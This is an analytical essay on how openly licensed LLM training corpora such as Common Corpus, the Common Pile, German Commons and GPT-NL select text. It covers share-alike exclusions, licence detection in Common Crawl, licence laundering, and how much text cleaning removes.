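CC BY-SA accounts for 74.8 billion tokens, or 3.7% of the corpus, and CC BY for almost four times as much. KL3M's rule rejects share-alike works and most CC BY works, so applying it to this corpus would remove far more CC BY text than share-alike text.

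Excluding share-alike text would remove at least 3.7% of the tokens in Common Corpus, and 16% if all 248 billion tokens not covered by the ten listed licence types were share-alike. Any unlisted licence must cover fewer than 1.9 billion tokens, so it would take more than 130 of them to account for the 248 billion. Missing licence records are a more likely explanation, and Kandpal and colleagues report that Common Corpus lacks full licence information for some sources.

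Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, give similar figures for a German corpus. Share-alike licences cover 7.93 billion tokens, which they report as 4.69% of the total. But their licence counts add up to 169 billion tokens, and the corpus has 154.56 billion. The difference is almost exactly the size of one source, a set of YouTube transcripts, which they may have counted twice. Share-alike licences cover 5.1% of the smaller total.

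By document the loss is much larger, at 30.6%. Share-alike documents average about 670 tokens and public domain documents about 9,100, because many of the latter are digitised books and newspapers. The loss also varies greatly by subject:

| Domain | Billions of tokens | Share-alike | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 72.67 | 0.01 | Under 0.1% |
| Cultural | 54.49 | 0.64 | 1% |
| Web | 19.89 | 4.15 | 21% |
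| Political | 3.57 | 2.68 | 75% |
| Scientific | 0.84 | 0.44 | 52% |

The legal and economic domains have no share-alike text. A developer who excludes share-alike from this corpus keeps nearly all the old newspapers and literature but loses Wikipedia, most of the political text and half of the small scientific section. The token count therefore understates the loss for a developer who needs current, factual prose.

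Some of the political loss depends on which licence developers assign to the text. Most of it comes from EuroVoc, a set of European Union documents that Gienapp and colleagues place under the European Union Public Licence, which has a share-alike condition. GPT-NL's developers reject share-alike text but include a EuroVoc collection. Two teams with the same rule could therefore build different corpora if they disagree about a source's licence.

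### Whether an open licence amounts to consent

Public domain works, which make up 57% of Common Corpus by token, have no owner to ask. For the rest, the argument for treating a licence as consent is that an author who chooses CC BY gives strangers permission in advance, including for uses the author cannot foresee. An author who wanted to approve each use could have kept all their rights. Creative Commons acknowledges that people often take its licences as permission for AI use, and attributes this to the licences' design, which combines broad permissions with limited conditions.

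Agreeing to unknown future uses under an open licence is weak consent to a particular one, especially one that few people had imagined. Some authors also had little choice of licence. Funders such as the European Commission require Creative Commons licences as a condition of research grants, according to an article in ERCIM News, so a CC BY notice on a paper may reflect the funder's wishes more than the researcher's. Authors who change their minds cannot withdraw permission from people who already have the work, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable.

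The number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023, which Kandpal and colleagues cite as evidence that many owners do not consent to training on their content. The evidence concerns websites in general, and the owners of openly licensed sites may feel differently.

A restrictive licence does not reliably show that an author objects to AI training. Creative Commons (2025) advises authors against choosing one to prevent training, because copyright law often permits training anyway and the restriction may block uses they would welcome, such as translation. According to its *CC License Guidance*, the only way to guarantee that AI will not use a work is not to share it. An author who dislikes AI training might therefore still choose CC BY, and a blogger who chose an NC licence in 2008 may have been thinking of commercial publishers.

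The date of a licence could help here. Someone who puts an essay under CC BY in 2026 can be expected to know that developers may train on it, which was not true in 2008. None of the four acceptance rules takes the date into account.

Developers can also ask for permission directly. Van Oort and colleagues worked with the Open State Foundation, a Dutch organisation, to collect text from sources whose rights holders had explicitly allowed scraping. Creative Commons is preparing a standard contract for AI developers who want bulk access to a collection, and Hollich expects public testing in early 2027. The first organisations to use it will be stewards of openly licensed and public domain collections, so developers will get agreement from the organisation that runs a collection, which may not have written any of the text.

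## Finding licensed pages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl does not record licences for the pages it copies, so developers have to look for a licence marker in each page's code. Software can search billions of pages for these markers, but some cover only a picture on the page, and many licensed pages have no marker that software recognises. Developers who want to be sure of a licence have therefore checked websites by hand. They have time to check only the largest sites, so they discard other pages that may well be licensed.

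### Searching for a link

Publishers usually put a web page under a Creative Commons licence by linking to the licence. The link's address contains the licence's abbreviation and version, such as "by-sa" and "4.0", so a program can identify the licence without interpreting the rest of the page. The program searches for these addresses with a regular expression, or regex, which describes a pattern of characters.

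*C4Corpus* (Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych, 2016) applied this method to the November 2015 snapshot, which has 2.05 billion records. The program searched each page's code for a licence link before text extraction, so it could still find notices in footers. It assigned each page to one of the six Creative Commons licences, to CC0 or to none. After extraction and deduplication, the corpus had just over 12 million pages, about 0.6% of the records, with 10.8 billion tokens in 53 languages.

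C4Corpus includes every Creative Commons licence, so some of it is not openly licensed. Its 7.7 million English pages divide as follows:

| Licence found | Pages (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY-SA | 3.08 | 40% |
| CC BY | 1.61 | 21% |
| CC0 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| Any licence with an NC or ND condition | 2.85 | 37% |
| Undetermined | 0.11 | 1.5% |

The Common Pile's rule would accept 61% of these pages, and GPT-NL's stricter rule 21%.

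The pages were also concentrated on a few sites. Twenty domains held 46% of them, and five sites in the Stack Exchange network held 20%. Wikipedia contributed only 72,522 English pages, a small fraction of the encyclopedia.

### Reading the page's structure

A regex can find a licence link but cannot easily determine where on the page it is. If a recipe site reserves all rights to its text but uses a CC BY photograph with a licence link in the caption, the program will mislabel the whole page as CC BY.

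C5, the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus, is an attempt to fix this. Bram Vanroy, a researcher at KU Leuven and the Dutch Language Institute, wrote the software, and van Oort and colleagues used the results for GPT-NL. The software parses each page, which means that it turns the code into a tree of nested elements, and then searches the tree for licences. The documentation, which appears on Ecosyste.ms' *commoncrawl-creativecommons* page, ranks the places where a licence can turn up, from most to least trusted:

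1. A meta tag, which describes the page to software and is invisible to readers.
2. JSON-LD, a block of structured data that search engines and other programs can read.
3. A link tag, an invisible pointer from the page to a related document.
4. An "a" tag, which is an ordinary clickable link.

If two licences appear in the same kind of tag, the software ranks one in the head (the part of the code that describes the page) first, then one in the footer. It lists every licence it finds, takes the top-ranked one as the page's likely licence, and records whether the licences differ.

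For the recipe page, C5 would record a CC BY licence found in a link outside the head and footer. A cautious developer could discard the page for that reason. If the site's footer put the text under CC BY-SA, the software would choose CC BY-SA and record that the photograph's licence differs.

Parsing is much slower than a regex search. C5's first release covers seven snapshots and eight languages, with 147.7 million documents and 149 billion tokens, 59% of them in English. All of this text comes from pages with a licence mark, but the share that is openly licensed is unknown. C5 includes pages under licences with non-commercial (NC) or no-derivatives (ND) conditions, and Vanroy did not remove duplicates or low-quality pages. He left those choices to users, but recorded whether each page also appears in FineWeb or FineWeb2 as a hint about its quality.

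The largest published search used a regex adapted from C4Corpus. For Ai2's *Dolma Creative Commons Common Crawl*, developers searched 52 snapshots for English pages, removed those with NC or ND licences, and applied quality rules and deduplication to each snapshot. The three collections can be compared by their English documents:

| Collection | Snapshots | English documents per snapshot | What the count covers |
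|---|---|---|---|
| C4Corpus | 1 | 7.7 million | All Creative Commons licences, without duplicates |
| C5 | 7 | 13.2 million | All Creative Commons licences, with duplicates |
| Ai2 | 52 | 5.0 million | Open licences, after quality rules and deduplication |

Open licences covered 61% of the English pages in C4Corpus, or 4.7 million pages, which is close to the average in Ai2's collection. A snapshot of around two billion pages therefore seems to yield about five million usable English pages with an open licence marker, or one page in 400.

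### False positives and misses

Some of those five million pages are not openly licensed. Habernal and colleagues describe three kinds of false positive. Some pages contain a licence link but are not licensed. Others show many photographs, each under its own licence. A blog's front page may gather articles under different licences without stating one for the blog itself, and the C4Corpus software labels such pages "undetermined".

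Knowing the marker's position only partly solves the problem with photographs. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer notice saying that the icons on a website are under CC BY. C5 treats the footer as a reliable location, but this notice covers none of the text. A program would have to read the words around the link to detect this, and Vanroy's documentation lists saving those words as still to be done. Structured data has the same problem, because it can describe a photograph as well as a page.

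In other cases the owner's intention is unclear. Kandpal and colleagues found notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY" and "Licensed under MIT-ish terms". A program can accept or reject these, but either choice will sometimes be wrong. Even owners who understand licences can contradict themselves, for example when a site's terms of service conflict with its instructions to crawlers.

Programs also miss licensed pages. Many owners announce a licence with an image badge, so a search for the words "CC BY" misses what Kandpal and colleagues call "a huge amount" of CC BY text. A program that looks for links to the licence will find these pages if the badge is linked, but neither search will find a badge that is only a picture.

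A search for Creative Commons links also misses pages on sites that state their licence only on a separate terms page. It misses text under other open licences, such as the UK's Open Government Licence, unless the page also links to a Creative Commons licence. And it misses most public domain text, which needs no licence.

The count of marked pages therefore includes some false positives and misses licensed pages that have no marker. Checking marked pages by hand can reveal the false positives. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many licensed pages are missed, which would require people to read a large sample of unmarked pages to find a few licensed ones.

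### Why an accurate detector can often be wrong

Habernal and colleagues tested their detector on 100 English pages that they had labelled by hand. Of the pages it flagged, 97.97% were licensed (precision), and it flagged every licensed page (100% recall). The test pages were an unusual set, so these high scores may not hold for other pages.

The 100 pages came from a separate crawl of sites already known to link to Creative Commons licences. The program found a licence on 98% of English pages in that crawl, but on only 1.1% of a sample of 14 million English pages from Common Crawl.

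The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 licensed pages, all of which the detector flagged, and three unlicensed pages, two of which it wrongly flagged. If that was the test set, three pages are too few to show how the detector treats unlicensed pages, which make up nearly all of Common Crawl. The recall figure may also be too high, because sites that use only picture badges or unusual wording were unlikely to enter the crawl.

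Precision depends on how common licensed pages are. Let p be the share of pages that are licensed, r the recall, and f the share of unlicensed pages that the detector wrongly flags. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector flags 99% of licensed pages and only 0.5% of unlicensed ones. Its results for a million pages would be:

| Licensed pages | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
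|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 960,300 | 150 | 99.98% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 4,500 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 4,950 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 4,975 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |

The detector classifies at least 99% of pages correctly in every row. But when only one page in 200 is licensed, half the pages it flags are unlicensed, because there are so many more unlicensed pages to misclassify.

The 0.5% row is plausible because its detector flags 9,925 pages in a million, or about 1%, close to the 1.1% flagged in the English sample from Common Crawl. A much better detector would fit that sample equally well. But to reach 98% precision on the sample, it could wrongly flag only about one in 4,300 unlicensed pages. Such a low error rate seems optimistic, given how many blogs credit a Creative Commons photograph, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

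Habernal and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Barbaresi and Würzner searched German WordPress blogs for Creative Commons links and reported an accuracy of 0.65 on about 2,500 automatically classified blogs. This gives some idea of how well link searches work on ordinary sites. Habernal and colleagues do not guarantee the licences in C4Corpus and tell users to check the original page.

A better detector would help, but it is often easier to select pages by website. Websites usually repeat the same footer on every page, so if the footer's licence covers the text on one page, it probably covers the text on thousands of others. A person can therefore check a large site once instead of checking each page. For this reason, both the Common Pile and GPT-NL moved from checking pages to checking domains.

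### The Common Pile's web pages

Kandpal and colleagues took the web part of the Common Pile from 52 snapshots dating from 2013 to 2024, about half of those available. They reviewed the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only the 537 where a Creative Commons licence applied to all the text. They discarded every domain outside the top 1,000.

Their published figures give three totals:

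| Stage | Documents | Amount of text | Documents kept from previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the per-snapshot counts | 259.7 million | 221.7 billion words | – |
| Raw release | 51.1 million | 260 GB | 20% |
| After final filtering | 6.9 million | 58 GB | 13% |

Only 2.6% of the documents and 5% of the text remained from the first stage to the last. The text figure assumes roughly 5.2 bytes per word, which puts the first row at about 1,150 GB.

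The count of 259.7 million documents almost certainly comes from before the domain check, so that check is unlikely to explain the first drop, which removed 80% of the marked pages. Kandpal and colleagues describe these documents as what remained "after filtering with our pipeline", which seems to include the domain check. But Ai2 publishes identical figures for every snapshot with a list of filtering steps that omits the check, and van Oort and colleagues link to a version of the dataset with "all domains" in its name.

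The earlier count was also made before any deduplication across snapshots, because Ai2's list applies to each snapshot separately. The drop to 51.1 million could therefore come from the domain check, the removal of duplicates, or both.

Duplicates alone could account for a drop of this size if each page appeared in about five of the 52 snapshots on average. FineWeb's text shrank by the same factor when its developers tried deduplicating across snapshots. Kandpal and colleagues also found so much duplication in their collection that they expected further snapshots to enlarge it only modestly.

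But duplicates probably do not explain the whole drop, because rejecting 463 of the largest domains in the domain check must also have removed some pages. Some duplicates may have stayed in the raw release until the final filtering removed them. If duplicates reduced the collection fivefold overall, the domain check and all the remaining filters would account for a further reduction of about 7.6 times. The published totals are not detailed enough to break this down further.

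The final filtering also shrinks the web subset for several reasons. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents that were short, toxic or insufficiently English, and used the DCLM quality classifier with a very low threshold to remove noise. They then deduplicated the whole Common Pile, treating two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word runs. Because this step compares web pages with the corpus's other 29 sources, it could remove a web copy of a Stack Exchange answer and keep the same answer in the official archive. That would shrink the web subset without removing any unique text from the corpus.

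The discarded documents averaged about 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 8.5 for those that remained, so the last stage kept only 13% of documents but 22% of bytes.

These counts are inexact. The copy of the raw release in Common Pile's Hugging Face collection (2025) has 61.6 million rows, a fifth more than the 51.1 million documents reported in the paper. With the larger number, 24% of documents would remain after the first drop instead of 20%.

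The list of approved domains has also changed. According to the dataset card for Common Pile's *Creative Commons Common Crawl*, the developers asked OpenAI's o3 model to identify which domains were openly licensed. Where the model disagreed with a human approval, a second team checked the domain by hand. The card still has "todo" in place of the number of domains they removed. It also mentions later corrections to the licences but gives the same 6,852,137 documents as the paper, so that figure may be out of date.

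The 58 GB of web text comes to about 14.5 billion tokens, a thousandth of FineWeb's 15 trillion. FineWeb covers nearly twice as many snapshots, but the licensed text is still less than 0.4% of the size of FineWeb's fully deduplicated version, which has 4 trillion tokens. Web pages make up only 3% of the filtered Common Pile by bytes.

The average number of marked pages per snapshot in Ai2's table fell from 6.4 million in 2014 to 4.1 million across the two snapshots from 2024. The later pages are longer, so the number of words per snapshot rose from 4.2 billion to 5.0 billion. Changes in which pages Common Crawl collects could explain some of this, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people license their writing.

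### From C5 to 37 million Dutch words

Van Oort and colleagues aimed for no false positives at all in the GPT-NL corpus. They filtered C5 in three steps:

1. They grouped the pages by domain and removed any without CC BY, CC0 or the Public Domain Mark.
2. They kept only pages with the marker in the header or footer, where it tends to apply to a whole site.
3. They ranked the remaining domains by amount of text, checked by hand those with more than 250,000 words, and kept the ones whose licence they could confirm.

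This left 37 million words. The GPT-NL corpus lists the filtered web text as Dutch only, at 0.04 billion tokens, and C5 contains 2.76 billion Dutch tokens, so the filter kept about 1.5% of the Dutch tokens. This rate is approximate because the Dutch total is rounded and the two counts may use different tokenizers. Comparing the 37 million words with all 149 billion tokens in C5 gives a misleading loss of 99.97%, which understates the Dutch retention rate roughly 50-fold. Van Oort and colleagues report no such check for the English, German or other pages, so the low overall figure is not evidence that those pages were wrongly marked.

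Even a loss of 98.5% does not mean that C5 was wrong about 98.5% of its Dutch text. The licence rule may explain most of it. In C4Corpus, the Dutch pages are far more one-sided than the English ones:

| Licence found | Dutch pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| CC BY-SA | 217,604 | 91% |
| Any licence with an NC or ND condition | 16,852 | 7% |
| CC BY or CC0 | 3,186 | 1.3% |
| Undetermined | 590 | 0.2% |

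If C5's Dutch text had the same mix of licences as C4Corpus, GPT-NL's exclusion of share-alike licences would remove nine tenths of it before the position rule and the hand checks were applied. The mix has probably changed since 2015, because otherwise those two steps would have removed almost nothing. C4Corpus also counts pages from one snapshot, while the C5 figure counts tokens from seven. Still, most of the missing Dutch text probably had a correctly detected licence that GPT-NL does not accept.

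Duplicates account for another part of the loss. C5 counts a page again each time it appears in one of the seven snapshots, while GPT-NL's cleaning removes duplicates. Van Oort and colleagues do not publish how much text remains after each step, so each cause's share of the loss is unknown.

The threshold for hand checks greatly limited which sites could be included. Every approved domain had more than 250,000 words, so at most about 150 domains can have supplied the 37 million words, unless later cleaning removed some of their text. A CC BY blog with 500 posts of 400 words each has 200,000 words, so if Common Crawl captured each post once, the blog would fall below the threshold and be excluded despite its licence.

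### Unlicensed text and unchecked text

Both projects discarded text from some sites because a person had checked them and could not confirm that the licence covered everything there, and from others because nobody had checked them.

| Result | Common Pile | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and approved | 537 domains | 37 million words |
| Checked and rejected | 463 domains | Not published |
| Not checked | Every domain outside the largest 1,000 | Domains with 250,000 words or fewer |

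The 463 rejected domains are the best available evidence that licence markers are often wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for pages, because Kandpal and colleagues approved a domain only if a Creative Commons licence applied to all of its text. A news site with its own articles under CC BY and agency reports under ordinary copyright would be rejected, even though many of its pages are openly licensed.

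On sites that host many authors, each author chooses their own licence terms, so no single decision about the domain can be right for all of them. Blogspot, one such site, was the second-largest English domain in C4Corpus, with 502,962 pages, and WordPress's hosting site had another 121,261. A developer could treat each blog as a separate site, but most blogs would then be too small to reach the top 1,000 or GPT-NL's threshold.

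The amount of text on the unchecked sites is uncertain. In C4Corpus, 20 domains had nearly half of the English pages, which suggests that the largest 1,000 domains cover most of the marked text. The remaining domains may include a large share of the individual authors, even if they hold only a modest share of the text. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Pile contains little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports, and the size cutoff probably contributes to this.

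A fairly small experiment could estimate how much licensed text the cutoff excludes. A developer could review 400 randomly chosen unchecked domains by hand, which would give the share that are fully licensed to within about five percentage points. Weighting the results by the amount of text on each site would give a rougher estimate of the tokens lost.

Language models could also reduce the human work of reviewing small sites. The Common Pile's developers used o3 to recheck domains that humans had already approved, so this step could only remove domains. A developer could instead have a model propose small sites for approval, then check a sample of its proposals by hand. The base-rate problem would be milder than in a search of the whole web, because every candidate site would already have at least one licence marker.

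## Corpora built from catalogued archives

The largest licensed corpora take most of their text from archives whose catalogues record the rights in each item or collection. Crawled web pages are only a small part of the Common Pile, and Common Corpus includes no general web crawl. The rest of their text comes from journals, patent offices, courts, libraries, wikis and code hosts. Developers can filter a catalogue by its licence or date field, which is far easier than working out what a licence badge in a web page's footer covers. This filtering is only as reliable as the catalogue, and the two corpora's builders disagree about which catalogues to trust.

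### Why developers turn to catalogues

Kandpal and colleagues found automatic licence detection good enough only for code, where they could use established licence-scanning software. For everything else, they relied on metadata from sources they trusted and had people check for signs that a licence was false.

Public domain status is even harder to detect from a single document, because there is no licence to look for. Only a minority of the collected public domain works carried the Public Domain Mark. Institutions more often declare the status of a whole collection, or mention it in a website's small print, as the US Government Publishing Office does. A program reading one transcript of a congressional hearing would miss that notice, but a person who reads the site's terms can clear the entire archive, which here supplied 2.7 million documents.

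Libraries sometimes have better records. Harvard's Institutional Books corpus holds almost a million public domain books that its library digitised through the Google Books project. According to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025), Harvard cleared over 93% of the works automatically using the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library run by research libraries. The corpus is not openly licensed, because Harvard allows only non-commercial use and forbids redistribution.

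Archives also hold text that web crawls mostly miss. When Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domains overlapped. Even where both corpora cover the same research paper, a crawl tends to capture the web page with the abstract, while Common Corpus has the full PDF.

### How the checks differ by source

The Common Pile's checks depend on what each source records:

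| Source | Evidence of open status | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | Licence designated by the journal | None described |
| arXiv | Licence chosen by the author | None described |
| Directory of Open Access Books | CC BY or CC BY-SA in the catalogue | The book must contain a recognised licence statement |
| The Stack v2 (code) | Results of licence-scanning software | If a repository has several licences, all must be open |
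| Wikis archived by volunteers | Licence in the archive's metadata | Removal of wikis with many song lyrics or transcripts |

People don't put licences on GitHub bug reports, but under the site's terms of service, an issue or comment inherits the licence of its repository. Kandpal and colleagues gathered about 177 million threads from 19 million repositories and kept only the threads whose repository had a licence approved by the Blue Oak Council, a body that vets software licences. This left 10 million repositories. The raw release has 30.3 million threads, or 17% of the original number, though other steps may have contributed to that drop.

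The place and date of publication are enough to show that an old American book is in the public domain. Kandpal and colleagues searched HathiTrust's catalogue for books published in the United States before 1929 and downloaded 137,127 of them. Many later books are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) cites a New York Public Library estimate of around 480,000 such books from 1929 to 1989. Nobody has identified the individual titles. The renewal forms are hard to match to the original registrations, and the Copyright Office has changed its numbering several times, so two works can share a number.

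Common Corpus needed more complicated rules because most countries protect a work until 70 years after its author's death. Langlais and colleagues looked up authors' death dates, partly in Wikidata. Where they could not identify the author, they generally accepted only titles published before 1884. That cutoff, 140 years before 2024, allows for an author living 70 years after publication and copyright lasting another 70. The rule can fail in rare cases. If a 20-year-old published a book in 1883 and died in 1955, copyright lasted until the end of 2025.

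They applied these rules only where they could not rely on a library's own clearance. Their German newspapers run to 1957 and their Europeana newspapers to 1990, both past the 1884 cutoff, so for some of this text the corpus relies on the libraries' clearance alone.

### Licence laundering

A licence field can be wrong because the person who filled it in did not own the work. YouTube lets uploaders choose between its standard licence and CC BY, and many choose CC BY for other people's material. Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, the research group behind the Common Pile, gives examples in *Building Public Data for LLMs*. They include clips from *Breaking Bad*, full episodes of *Sailor Moon* and parodies containing long scenes from an Avengers film.

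A collection of posts from the technology forum Hacker News was harder to judge than these examples, which are easy to spot because the works are famous. An account called "Y Combinator", the name of the company that runs the forum, posted the collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle under MIT and CC0 licences. The company could not confirm that it had authorised the release, and the forum prohibits commercial use. Kandpal and colleagues left the collection out.

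People often launder licences without meaning to, by modifying a dataset they have downloaded and uploading it again under whatever licence seems reasonable. Biderman cites an audit of datasets on Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code that found licence information was missing or wrong in most cases.

As a rule, the Common Pile includes a source only if its builders are confident that the copyright holder supplied the licence. Biderman describes two exceptions, one for records from HathiTrust and the Library of Congress and one for government works whose status is set by law. The human auditors originally asked whether they could use a source. Biderman reports that having them look for a reason to disqualify it instead left less usable text but made the results much more reliable.

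### The disagreement over OpenAlex and YouTube Commons

Common Corpus uses two sources that the Common Pile rejected for unreliable licences. OpenAlex is a research catalogue that records each item's licence and links to the original. YouTube Commons contains transcripts of 2,063,066 videos marked CC BY.

Langlais and colleagues argue that missing licence information had held back the reuse of scientific papers, and that the OpenAlex catalogue largely made their science collection possible. They kept items marked CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 or public domain. They found 191.6 billion tokens through the catalogue, or 68% of the science collection and almost a tenth of the whole corpus. For the videos, they relied on the standardised CC BY licence that YouTube offers uploaders.

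Kandpal and colleagues reply that OpenAlex is known for inaccurate licence information, citing a 2023 analysis by Jahn, Haupka and Hobert. Biderman says YouTube Commons has a high error rate but gives no figure.

False licence labels on YouTube and in OpenAlex probably have different causes. A false CC BY label on a YouTube video is licence laundering by the uploader. With OpenAlex, the publisher may have stated the correct terms and the catalogue recorded them wrongly. A developer could catch many of those errors by requiring a licence statement in the PDF, as the Common Pile does for open access books. That check would not help with YouTube, where the false label is on the original page.

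Kandpal and colleagues built a replacement for YouTube Commons from over 2,000 channels that publish their own material. Many are run by companies, governments or universities with a financial reason to get licences right. The team confirmed that the channels were official, checked samples of their CC BY videos and dropped any channel where they found a single video with a licensing problem. The collection has 1.1 million videos, more than half as many as YouTube Commons, and over 470,000 hours of speech.

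OpenAlex is harder to replace. The Common Pile's research papers and abstracts total 371 GB before cleaning, or roughly 93 billion tokens, which is about half the number Common Corpus drew from OpenAlex alone.

The Common Pile is also less strict about papers than its rule suggests. Its largest scholarly source is peS2o, Ai2's collection of academic papers. Kandpal and colleagues selected 6.3 million of its papers using licence data from Semantic Scholar, another third-party catalogue. They publish no error rate for Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, so it is hard to tell how much safer it was to use Semantic Scholar.

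The Common Pile's advantage over Common Corpus is that its builders were choosier about who had supplied the licence and checked more of the results by hand. Open Future overstates the difference by saying that the Common Pile's curators reviewed individual works while Common Corpus relied on declarations about whole collections. The curators did not read each of the Common Pile's 6.3 million papers, and Common Corpus records a licence for most of its documents.

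The two teams agree on the principle. Biderman and Langlais both contributed to the best-practice paper by Baack and colleagues, which uses the same Open Definition as the Common Pile. They differ on how much error to tolerate, for which there is no accepted standard. Biderman gives the example of an audit of 1,000 papers that finds seven wrong licences. Should a developer use the other 993, and what would the answer be if the audit found 70 errors?

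Removing the papers that failed the audit would barely help with a large catalogue. At an error rate of 0.7%, about 44,000 of peS2o's 6.3 million papers would have the wrong licence, and at 7% about 440,000 would. Checking all 6.3 million by hand is not feasible. Weinberg (2025), in *do open datasets matter*, mentions having written a whole blog post about clearing a single image.

### Common Corpus by collection and language

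Common Corpus divides its two trillion tokens into six collections:

| Collection | Main contents | Billions of tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886.0 | 44% |
| Open Government | Patents, laws, court cases, financial filings | 407.1 | 20% |
| Open Code | Source code | 283.2 | 14% |
| Open Science | Research papers and theses | 281.2 | 14% |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts | 73.2 | 4% |
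| Open Semantic | Wikidata facts written out as text | 68.0 | 3% |

American patent documents supply 200.5 billion tokens, about half of the government collection. Digitised American newspapers supply almost as many. The Wikidata text consists of bare statements such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", repeated in every language for which Wikidata has a translation.

Nine languages have more than ten billion tokens each:

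| Language | Billions of tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English | 968.8 | 48% |
| French | 275.4 | 14% |
| German | 112.1 | 6% |
| Spanish | 46.5 | 2% |
| Latin | 36.0 | 2% |
| Italian | 24.7 | 1% |
| Polish | 12.1 | 0.6% |
| Greek | 11.4 | 0.6% |
| Portuguese | 10.3 | 0.5% |

These proportions reflect which institutions digitise and release their holdings rather than how many people speak each language. Latin ranks above Italian. Maltese, an official EU language, has 3.6 billion tokens, while Chinese has 2.2 billion and Hindi less than half a billion.

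Much of the older text came from scans, so it contains recognition errors. Langlais and colleagues trained a correction model, OCRonos, from Meta's Llama 3. On badly damaged pages, it can rewrite the text instead of just correcting it. The Common Pile's rule against text generated by language models would probably exclude pages rewritten this way, even though the originals are in the public domain.

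### What cleaning removed from the Common Pile

The Common Pile is often described as an eight-terabyte corpus. Kandpal and colleagues put the raw release at 7,558 GB and the cleaned version at 1,838 GB, so 24% of the bytes remain. Grouping their 30 sources shows where the loss occurred:

| Sources | Before cleaning (GB) | After cleaning (GB) | Retention rate, by bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from the Stack v2 | 4,775 | 260 | 5% |
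| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 66% |
| Wikis outside Wikimedia | 438 | 14 | 3% |
| Research papers and abstracts | 371 | 351 | 95% |
| Web pages | 261 | 58 | 22% |
| Public domain books | 244 | 137 | 56% |
| Government and court documents | 169 | 128 | 76% |
| Online discussions | 165 | 135 | 82% |
| Wikimedia wikis | 91 | 57 | 63% |
| Everything else | 48 | 38 | 79% |
| Published total | 7,558 | 1,838 | 24% |

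(The rows add up to slightly more than the published totals.)

Cleaning removed 5,720 GB, of which 4,515 GB (79%) was code. It cut the rest of the corpus from 2,783 GB to 1,578 GB, or 57% of its original size. If the volunteer-archived wikis are also excluded, the share kept rises to two thirds.

All the code in the first column had already passed the licence check. Kandpal and colleagues then limited it to 15 languages and formats, removed files with features such as very long lines, and used classifiers to select educational, well-documented code. They also reduced web page files to plain text. About 32% of the files remained, but only 5% of the bytes. The average file size fell from 22 to 3.7 kilobytes, so large files accounted for much of the discarded data.

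Another developer could apply the same licence rule and keep far more code. Common Corpus draws its 283 billion tokens of code from both versions of the Stack. At the 2.5 bytes per token that Ai2 measured for code in Dolma, that is about 700 GB, nearly three times as much code as in the cleaned Common Pile.

Outside code, the losses mostly reflect the condition of the text. Research papers lost only 5%, partly because Ai2 had already cleaned peS2o. Scanned books lost 44%, and one of their filters removes pages where recognition errors make the words look improbable. The volunteer-archived wikis had 219 million documents averaging two kilobytes, and Kandpal and colleagues set a high minimum length for them. The figures also include duplicates removed across all 30 sources.

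A small part of the loss could still be due to licences. Kandpal and colleagues removed wikis with signs of laundering "after preprocessing", and it is unclear whether this was before they measured the raw size. Even if these removals accounted for the wikis' entire loss of 424 GB, that would be only 7% of what cleaning removed.

The cleaned corpus has about 460 billion tokens, at four bytes per token. Patents make up 36% of its bytes, up from 13% in the raw release. Common Corpus has two trillion tokens, but its builders cleaned the text more lightly, so the two totals are not directly comparable. They trained their own smaller model on a filtered subset of about one trillion tokens.

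### Licence losses before the first published count

The size table makes arXiv look almost untouched. Its papers went from 21 GB to 19 GB. But the table starts with papers whose authors had chosen an open licence, and most authors had not. The Common Pile includes the abstract of every arXiv paper, which gives a count of the whole archive, and similar counts exist for two other sources:

| Source | Before licence selection | After licence selection | Retention rate |
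|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 2,538,935 | 321,336 | 13% of papers |
| GitHub repositories with discussions | 19 million | 10 million | 53% of repositories |
| Python Enhancement Proposals | 661 | 656 | 99% of documents |

The last row covers design documents for the Python programming language, nearly all of which their authors placed in the public domain. The arXiv rate may slightly overstate the effect of licences, because Kandpal and colleagues could convert only papers with LaTeX source files.

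If the excluded arXiv papers were as long as the included ones, the whole archive would be about 166 GB. Selection would then have removed around 145 GB, compared with the 2 GB that cleaning removed. The comparison is less clear for the Stack v2. Langlais and colleagues give its full size as 67.5 terabytes. The Common Pile's openly licensed part is 7% of that, but duplicate files may account for some of the difference.

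German Commons shows the same effect in a corpus whose builders did run a licence filter at the end. Gienapp and colleagues report how much of the input text each stage of their pipeline removed:

| Stage | Share of input removed |
|---|---|
| Quality filter | 46.41% |
| Deduplication | 2.7% |
| Licence and personal-data filter | 0.08% |
| Remaining text | 50.73% |

Most of the first loss was text in other languages from multilingual sources, along with very short documents such as Wikipedia redirect pages. Most sources kept between 70% and 95% of their text.

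The last filter removed only 0.08% because Gienapp and colleagues had already chosen their sources by licence, and that figure excludes the text they rejected beforehand. They began with the German part of Common Corpus, which stricter licence and quality criteria reduced from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion before the pipeline started. They do not say how much of that 38% loss was due to licences. They also left out datasets where an open licence covered only the collection, and from open platforms such as Hugging Face they took only uploads by parties they trusted.

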